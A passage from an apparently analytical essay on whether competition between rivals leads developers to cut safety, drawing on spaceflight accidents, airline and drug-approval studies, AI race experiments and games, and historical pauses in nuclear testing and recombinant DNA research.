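The number wouldn't explain Komarov's death even if it were correct, because the commission in charge didn't know about the parachute defect that killed him. There is also no good evidence that time pressure caused the defect.

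But a deadline that didn't create a fault can still leave it in place. The Soviets skipped a further uncrewed flight that would probably have exposed this fault. That shortcut is well documented, and it very likely led to Komarov's death.

The rival's part in the failure is harder to establish. The Soviets wanted to catch up with the Americans, but the May Day celebrations and the engineers' optimism would have existed even without an American rival.

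### Deadlines without a rival

The inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia accidents left the fullest record of how deadlines affect safety, but they can't show how a rival affects it, because NASA wasn't racing anyone at the time.

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints a Rogers Commission recommendation that described "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The pressure came from paying customers and a national policy of relying on the shuttle for most launches. Some contract workers put in 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready for its last flight.

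None of this caused the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, to fail on a cold morning. The schedule's closest link to the failure was in the reviews before launch. NASA held its main review of Challenger's readiness while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle's boosters had damaged O-rings. Engineers finished inspecting them four days after the main review, but the results were available for a lower-level review the day before launch. The Rogers Commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

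In its chapter on why NASA launched, the Commission put more weight on failures of communication. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying at temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

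According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the Commission's report at first led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who broke rules under pressure to produce. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan calls this the amoral calculator model, in which a firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it would lose.

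After working through the archives, she proposed a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Each time O-rings came back damaged from a successful flight, engineers and managers accepted a little more damage as normal, until they no longer saw it as a warning. PSNet's *Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, adds that knowledge of the problem was scattered among groups that kept information to themselves.

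*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) lists "production pressures" among the features of the culture Vaughan describes, but she disputes that managers knowingly compromised safety to meet a launch date. If they did, they would have waited without a deadline, whereas if they sincerely thought the O-rings were safe enough, they would probably have launched even on a relaxed schedule.

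NASA had called off the launch the day before the accident because of crosswinds. This is some evidence for Vaughan's account, since it shows that managers would accept a delay for a danger they recognised. But it isn't decisive, because a crosswind delays only one launch, while a new temperature limit could have disrupted flights every winter.

The two explanations can also both be true. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, thought that when engineers can't keep up with a launch schedule, people gradually relax the safety criteria so that they can still approve flights in time. On that view, people take risks unknowingly because the schedule leaves them too little time to discover those risks.

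Columbia had a more definite deadline. NASA had overspent on the space station and planned to win back the trust of Congress and the White House by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board there was no undue pressure, while the workforce said there was. The board believed the workforce, and monthly briefings from before the accident supported the workforce's account. More than half the slides typically dealt with how many spare days remained before the Node 2 launch.

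In October 2002, foam insulation broke off the fuel tank during an Atlantis flight and damaged a booster. Managers had classed every earlier foam loss they knew of from that spot as an anomaly, which they had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time they made the crucial decision to ask only for an analysis, and they let its due date slip until after the next two flights. Delaying the first of those flights would have made the Node 2 date impossible to meet. On the second, Columbia's, foam from the same spot fatally damaged the wing.

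The board's formal finding is only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions. The deadline passes a hoop test because it was in force when managers first departed from their usual practice. But it explains at most the last step in a long process, not why managers had grown used to foam in the first place. Debris had damaged the shuttle's tiles since the first flight in 1981, and one NASA office was already calling the damage an accepted risk in 1992.

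The board's report also describes Columbia as a case of the normalisation of deviance. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan wrote most of the report's eighth chapter, so the description is not independent support for her argument.

### What inquiries miss

In hindsight, a warning that came true stands out from the others, as Paige's letter does now. When Shea received it, he was also dealing with a cabin control system that had caught fire in a test and with fuel tanks that might explode. To judge whether the deadline made him ignore a clear warning, one would need to know how many equally worrying letters came to nothing, and nobody keeps a record of those.

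Inquiries are also most thorough when people have died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* reports that the investigation covered more than 30,000 documents and more than 200 formal interviews. In 1988, debris had knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the shuttle may have escaped burning through only because a thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath. Engineers studied the damage, but there was no inquiry nearly as large. Twenty years earlier, Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy had seen this problem in the Apollo fire, and commented that they were disturbed to think serious failings in the programme might never have come to light without the fire.

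Uneven searching can mislead investigators even about hardware. Five of the seven known foam losses from the spot that shed the foam that fatally damaged Columbia were on Columbia's flights, and the board at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend. Then it realised that Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most shuttles. Cameras had captured the spot on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. Camera coverage may not explain the whole difference, because foam came off in 19% of Columbia's photographed flights and only about 4% of the others. But a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

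Studying only disasters exaggerates the effect of haste. Suppose 800 of 1,000 otherwise identical projects are rushed.

| Projects | Disaster | No disaster | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 hurried | 24 | 776 | 3% |
| 200 unhurried | 4 | 196 | 2% |

Haste accounts for only eight of the 28 disasters. Hurried projects had 24 of them, but would still have had 16 if they had slowed down. Investigators who look only at the disasters find haste in 86% of them and may well mistakenly conclude that it causes most disasters, because they leave out the 776 hurried projects in which nothing went wrong.

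The same 28 disasters could also mean that haste is extremely dangerous. If only 100 of the 1,000 projects had been in a hurry, their disaster rate would be 24%, compared with less than half a percent for the rest. Investigators can't tell these two cases apart without counting the successes.

Witnesses may also have reasons to overstate or understate the role of pressure. A manager who admits to feeling pressure may be admitting to a bad decision, so denials like those of NASA's senior managers in 2003 are weak evidence on their own. An engineer whom managers overruled looks better if those managers were obsessed with dates. An agency that wants a larger budget may benefit from a finding that it had too little time and money. The most useful evidence is usually what people wrote before the accident, because they didn't yet know what they would have to excuse.

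### Grading a claim

The table applies the same questions to the two accidents that happened during a race.

| Question | Apollo fire | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rival set the deadline or make it harder to move? | Yes at first; by 1967 it was also a presidential promise and a management tool | Partly; May Day mattered too |
| Did the deadline lead to a specific shortcut? | Probably; Webb admitted putting off some known improvements | Probably; the Soviets launched a man after three troubled uncrewed flights |
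| Did the shortcut create the fault or leave it in place? | Unclear; nobody knows what lit the fire, and the use of pure oxygen was older than the deadline | It left the fault in place; no sign that it created it |
| Is there another good explanation? | Overconfidence after years of safe tests | Engineers' optimism about their repairs |
| Does the best evidence date from before the accident? | Partly; Paige's letter does, Webb's testimony doesn't | Yes, Kamanin's journal |
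| Did haste contribute? | Plausible | Likely |
| Did the rival contribute? | Plausible, but weakly supported | Plausible |

New evidence could change these grades. If a Soviet document from early 1967 showed that officials had rejected another uncrewed flight because of Apollo, the rival's role in Komarov's death would move from plausible to likely. A similar memo about the Apollo timetable would not be enough to raise the grade for the Apollo fire, because someone would still have to connect the timetable to whatever started the fire.

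## Do competitors cut safety when many cases are compared?

Comparing many projects avoids a weakness of accident inquiries, which seldom cover hurried projects that came to no harm. The ideal study would take several hundred dangerous projects, randomly assign a rival to half of them and count the accidents. Nobody has run such a study, and researchers have instead studied scientists racing to publish, airlines short of money, regulators with deadlines to meet and volunteers playing games.

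### Racing to publish

The best evidence about rivalry itself comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when each team collected its data and submitted its result. The archive also scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores measure research quality, not safety, although by one published standard about 35% of the structures from universities and companies were not clear enough to use in designing drugs.

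Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams had worked on the same or nearly the same protein and the loser had already submitted its structure when the winner's became public. About 8% of the university and company structures had been in such a race. But scientists hurry when they fear rivals, whether or not those rivals exist. So Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using facts known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They expected promising proteins to attract more competitors.

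They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this scale with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were about four percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Scientists finished them two and a half months, or 11%, sooner. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a drop that would move a typical structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

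Important proteins might be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimate by only 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and have less reason to race. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for everyone else. Their work was also worse on promising proteins, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the decline among other scientists was about 0.4 standard deviations larger. The genomics groups spent longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the extra 0.4 to competition and consider it a cautious estimate, since the genomics groups may race a little too.

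One result fits less well, because structures that had actually been in a race took about five months less than the rest but were of practically the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that their record of races poorly measures the competition scientists feared, which would hide much of the effect. They found a large effect on quality when they estimated it indirectly, using human proteins, which attract more competitors. That method works only if competition is the only reason human proteins differ in quality from others. The evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is therefore more direct than the evidence that it makes their work worse.

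A survey experiment supports both claims, but one more strongly than the other. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating the main experiment, was only 3.4% lower. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar patterns in most of the other fields it covered. The likelihood of a rival was assigned at random, so it caused the difference in the answers. But people may behave differently on a real project, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted for the larger survey completed it.

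Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex (2019) had people play a laboratory game that imitated research. When the reward went to the first player to guess correctly, players gathered less information and guessed less accurately than players with no competitor.

People can rush even when a contest isn't winner-takes-all. Scientists lose less when another team publishes first than many of them fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though their work received less attention.

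Scientists can also redo poor work, whereas a developer cannot undo a fatal accident caused by haste. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but improved structures took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Airlines short of money

Airline accidents are hard to conceal, so economists can measure safety directly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

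The basic estimate fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have managers who are better at both profit and safety.

Rose found the clearest link between profits and accidents among small airlines, and no clear link among the largest. She also examined incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, from 1981 to 1986. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer incidents after more profitable years, but large airlines reported more. Incident figures are harder to interpret than accident figures because a careful airline may report problems that a careless one ignores.

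Low profits put pressure on an airline to save money, whether they result from competition, a recession or expensive fuel. The period Rose studied does include a sharp increase in competition, because the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and new carriers entered the market. She found no rise in accident risk afterwards. That is some evidence against the claim that more competition always means less safety, but federal safety rules remained in force and may have prevented harm that competition would otherwise have caused.

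Peter Madsen, who also worked on the studies of rocket launches, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, his university, he found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. For every 10% that profits deviated from the target, the chance of an accident was 7% lower.

If Madsen is right, the most dangerous airline is one that can just reach its financial target by saving a little more. Some race models make a similar prediction about closely matched rivals. But Madsen's airlines were trying to meet their own targets, so his result supports the models' reasoning without showing that rivals have the same effect.

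### Approving drugs before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for quicker decisions. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. That year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if it led to the drug's withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label.

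The FDA disputed the figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not replicate them, and that an FDA official said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted he and his colleagues had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had gaps too. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

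The link remained after the corrections, but the higher rate went from nearly five times the lower one to three times. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 others, so a few more corrections could change the ratio again. Haste could explain the link, but so could the risks of the drugs themselves, since a risky drug may be harder to assess and therefore take longer to review, bringing it closer to the deadline.

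Later studies make the link more credible. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times had more harmful effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The difficulty of the drugs probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it is hard to see why the most difficult ones would be ready just before a holiday.

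Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to meet internal targets, an explanation that involves no rival. A deadline is enough to make people hurry, as it was with the R-16 missile.

### Answering a rival's risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online to race each other, told each to act as a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and tied players split the prize.

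A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone in the 90% group who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 45% risk.

Even in that group, players were tempted to take risks. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, each player earned 59 units if both always played safe, but could expect only about 7 if both always chose unsafe development. A player who made just one unsafe move against an opponent who always played safe, however, could expect about 99 units, because they would take the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it. In the 10% group, players had little reason to hold back, since two who always took risks could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than if both had played safe.

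Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their paper is inconsistent about how that group behaved. A caption describes these players as taking fewer risks than the others, but the regression estimates suggest they took more.

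The main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not commit to testing in advance, so they are more likely to be flukes. The clearest finding was that the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 80% higher when the opponent had just made one, so a 50% chance would become about 65%. In the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered beforehand, the odds rose by only about a third, which was not quite statistically significant. Each move also depended on the whole history of the game, so even a firm association would not prove that one unsafe move caused the next.

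The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, so the idea doesn't depend on this experiment alone.

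Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. An unsafe move also raised the risk of a setback only for the player who made it, although the opponent lost some ground and 0.4 units of that round's pay. If the move endangered both players, the opponent might see caution as pointless because the other player could destroy everything anyway, as in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies. Or the opponent might become more careful to avoid adding to the danger.

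### Feeling safer after a lucky escape

Developers may also take more risks after a near miss for reasons unrelated to a rival. In one experiment in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged a manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed space mission. They rated the manager much more favourably if the mission had escaped disaster by luck than if it had failed, even though the manager had made the same decisions.

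In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to keep driving. They knew that a severe storm was 95% likely and had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38% risk of losing the rover. About three-quarters of those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with only 13% of those without that information.

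The earlier escapes were some evidence that the rover was sturdy, and a participant who doubted the 40% figure could reasonably have lowered it. Dillon and Tinsley think people instead count a near miss as a success and feel safer, even if the stated odds haven't changed. With Matthew Cronin, they later found that people became more cautious if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen.

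These participants all became bolder without a competitor. When a developer continues after a near miss and cites a rival as the reason, the lucky escape may already have made continuing feel safe. How engineers describe the near miss to their managers could therefore affect the decision as much as news of the rival does.

### Playing out an AI race

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI in which players act as governments and companies and decide how to develop the technology. Facilitators who ran the sessions over four years observed that races made the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises could change the course of development.

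This is weak evidence about what real governments would do. The game's designers decided how much a lead was worth and how likely haste was to cause a disaster, so a dangerous race may partly reflect their assumptions. The findings are also the impressions of the people who ran the game, and they had no comparable sessions without a rival. And the players had nothing real to lose. Such games are better at revealing possibilities that a mathematical model leaves out. The sessions showed how much can depend on cybersecurity, for example, because a leader that can't protect its AI from theft may lose its advantage.

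### What happens when rivals share the danger?

The studies of scientists, airlines and regulators all suggest that people take less care when spending a little more time or money could mean losing something they want. A rival can cause this, but so can a budget or a deadline. The size of the effect varies a great deal. In the survey of structural biologists, the prospect of a rival cut the time they planned to spend by a third but hardly changed the checks they planned, so evidence that a race makes developers faster does not show how much more dangerous it makes them.

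None of this research measures how two rival states behave when an accident by either could be catastrophic for both. Airlines and protein scientists can do much to protect themselves by being careful, whatever their competitors do, but a state facing a shared hazard can't. There have also been too few races between states for a statistical comparison. If a race had ended in an accident that killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the recorded races would look reassuring however great the danger had been.

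Researchers could study part of the question by changing Fernández Domingos and Han's game so that one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings. Some pairs would play this version, others would play the original, and a third group would develop the technology alone. The comparison would show whether sharing the danger makes people more careful or a reckless rival makes them abandon caution. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, but the experiment would include the shared danger that makes the argument about racing a rival most serious.

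## Can rivals slow down together?

Premise 6 of the rival argument rules out any milder alternative to continuing development, including an agreement with the rival. But governments and scientists have tried several such alternatives, sometimes with rivals they deeply distrusted. One of the best documented is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958.

### Three years without nuclear tests

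Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of radioactive fallout turned people around the world against testing. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. The timing suited the Soviets, who had just finished an intense series of tests when the Americans were about to begin one. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) quotes President Eisenhower's complaint that the Soviets had put their condition "in small type".

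Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it in case a pause followed. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring system could detect. They concluded that 170 posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

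Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the others did. All three countries hurried to test before the deadline, much as Britain had hurried at Windscale when it expected a ban. The Soviets ran 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the pause should have begun. Eisenhower overlooked the late tests, partly because he thought both sides had been doing "more testing than thinking".

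In January 1959, President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that monitors might miss underground explosions of up to about 20 kilotons, not five as the Geneva experts had estimated. American negotiators therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford say the new data were misleading and the experts' estimate was not far wrong, but nobody knew that at the time.

The Soviets regarded inspection as spying, and Khrushchev was still exaggerating his missile force. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". McDonnell recommends inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become a way of gathering intelligence. Such inspections may have been impossible in this case.

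The agreed pause expired at the end of 1959, but neither side tested for another 20 months. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, while the Soviets promised to abstain as long as the Western powers did. Even the meaning of "test" was uncertain, since Eisenhower had secretly approved nuclear experiments with a force of less than a pound of TNT. In April 1961, American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated, because exposure would embarrass them too much, but officials in Washington still worried that they might.

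The pause ended publicly. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviets announced that they would resume testing, and they exploded a bomb two days later. The Americans followed on 15 September with a hastily arranged series of tests that produced little useful data. Better detectors would not have prevented this, though the dispute over detection had kept the two sides from turning an informal promise into a treaty. The Soviets must also have prepared in advance, and when either side can end a pause overnight, the side that prepares first has an advantage.

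### What the 1963 treaty kept

By 1963, the Americans had reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy would consider five or six. The Soviets offered two or three.

They argued over such small numbers because the number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose at random. They would have a 68% chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, 35% with eight, and 14% with three. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, and even a 14% chance might deter a government that feared exposure. For that reason, some American officials were willing to accept an imperfect system, but conservative senators were not.

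The three governments finally agreed to leave underground tests out of the ban and prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could detect without inspectors. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended fallout from the superpowers' atmospheric nuclear tests. American health agencies tentatively estimated in 2001 that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because both superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

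The superpowers stopped the nuclear tests whose fallout endangered everyone, but kept testing underground to compete with each other. They could do this because they did not need fallout to improve their bombs.

### Biologists wait for rules

Competing scientists paused some of their research in 1974. Biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a laboratory might create a dangerous microbe. In April, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues decided to ask researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work with the technique could continue.

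Berg's group published its appeal in July. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that they all observed the pause. An international conference met at Asilomar, California, the following February and developed guidelines that allowed the research to resume.

Nobody inspected the biologists' laboratories, so a secret experiment could have escaped notice. But a biologist who broke the pause could not have published the result without revealing the violation, and scientists get little credit for unpublished work. Competition continued, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, midway through the pause. Delaying some experiments for seven months put nobody behind their rivals, as long as everyone else waited too.

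### The rival that cheated

Governments, unlike biologists, can benefit from work they never publish, so biological weapons are the best example for the view that rivals won't stop.

The United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Americans and Soviets removed on-site inspection from the British draft before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

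The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities. One of its aims was to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that Berg's group had asked biologists to postpone. At least seven plants could produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the truth from the director of a Soviet institute who defected in October 1989, 17 years after the signing.

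The Soviets gained less than this effort might suggest. By 1990, they had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, but their stockpiles still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Their bombers and bomblets could reach Europe and China, but no part of the United States except Alaska. The weapons also could not deter anyone because they were secret, as Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. He thinks military planners may have wanted them partly for use against the survivors of a nuclear war. NATO countries were poorly prepared for such an attack, so the cheating could have mattered a great deal if that war had happened.

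In peacetime, some of the benefit went to Soviet biologists, who wanted to catch up with Western genetics. Zilinskas says they got the money for this by stressing the military uses of genetics.

Soviet scientists also heard a version of the rival argument in official briefings, which told them that the United States was still making biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief until mid-1971 by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas as suggesting that false information may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work. Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the false information had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet documents he relied on never mention the reports, but those documents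 date from 1986 onwards, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Premise 4 was true here, since the Soviet Union did not stop. American restraint was still defensible, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had decided that biological weapons had little military use. Building more biological weapons would have created new dangers at home without protecting anyone from Soviet ones. The more serious mistake may have been trusting a treaty that did not require inspections, although the Soviets would probably have refused to sign one that did.

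### An offer to share the Moon

In Vienna in June 1961, Kennedy made Khrushchev an offer more ambitious than a pause, suggesting that their countries go to the Moon together. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy made the offer public at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, proposing "a joint expedition to the moon" (quoted in The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo*). If the two countries had landed together, neither could have gained prestige by arriving first.

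Few people on either side welcomed the idea. The Soviet government was noncommittal, and some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society. He also had less to offer a joint expedition than the Americans supposed, because he had not yet approved a crewed landing programme. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* reports that most observers in the United States took the offer as a sign that the country could not meet its deadline for a landing or no longer wanted to pay for one.

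Kennedy died in November. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent, in a clause reproduced in the Digital Public Library of America's *The Beginnings of Cooperation*. President Johnson dropped the idea and continued with Apollo.

### Between stopping and racing

Most milder options need much less trust than a joint expedition. A developer can pause only the hazardous activity, as NASA did with crewed flights and the US Navy did with deep dives. This works only when the hazardous activity isn't also the one that puts the developer ahead in the race.

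A developer can also stop on condition that its rival does, as the superpowers did in 1958. It then risks falling behind only while a breach goes unnoticed. Both sides need to define what they are stopping and tolerate some doubtful cases. If Eisenhower had treated the two late Soviet tests as a breach, the moratorium might have ended in its first week.

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead to improve safety without needing anything from its rival. NASA in effect did this after the Apollo 1 fire, and it still landed people on the Moon before the Soviet Union could.

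Developers seldom know how large their lead is. Suppose a developer would certainly win if it didn't stop to make a repair, and its lead is equally likely to be anything from nothing to 12 months. Its victory would carry a 30% risk of disaster without the repair and 5% with it. Even if the developer saw no value in the rival's victory, the repair would be worthwhile if it took less than about three months. If a safe victory by the rival were worth half as much to the developer as its own, and the rival's victory carried a 20% risk of disaster, the repair would be worthwhile if it took less than nearly five and a half months.

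Finally, a developer can share its safety methods. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without a code from arming the weapon. American officials described the idea publicly, hoping that the Soviets would adopt something similar, but kept the detailed designs secret. In 1971, the two countries agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. The Soviets developed their own controls, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

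Telling the Soviets about weapon locks made sense because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Other safety methods are riskier to share. A technique that stops a rocket from exploding also makes it a better rocket, and a rival that feels safer may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader may get something in return for what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states whose research produces small discoveries and may eventually lead to a breakthrough, such as transformative AI. The breakthrough benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research costs money, and in each period it may cause an accident that hurts both states.

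Under one proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, cooperation ends for good. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives tested knowledge without doing the research itself. The expected number of accidents in each period falls by half because only one state is experimenting.

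Sharing knowledge with the laggard keeps it close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Paying the laggard to stay out seems simpler, but the gap would keep growing. Eventually the laggard might be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start.

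Whether both sides accept the deal can depend on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. When the gap is two, both accept. When it is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to keep sharing. Even lowering the stakes may not help. If the cost of losing in this example falls from 4 to 1, there is no deal at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

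Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold when the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that the breakthrough is distant or accidents are harmful enough. But the bargain restrains only the laggard, while the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough. After a safety failure, the leader would still have to decide whether to pause, though it could no longer cite the laggard as a reason to continue.

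Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, since many states also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some studies have even found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb.

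### Which pauses held?

| Pause | Could others see a breach? | Likely time to detect one | When could work resume? | Gain from cheating | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | In the atmosphere, yes; underground, not always | Weeks for large tests | No agreed condition after 1959 | Moderate | Almost three years |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Yes | Weeks | After three months' notice of withdrawal | Small, since underground tests were legal | Yes, between the superpowers |
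| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Once someone published | Months | When a conference had agreed on rules | Small | Yes, for seven months |
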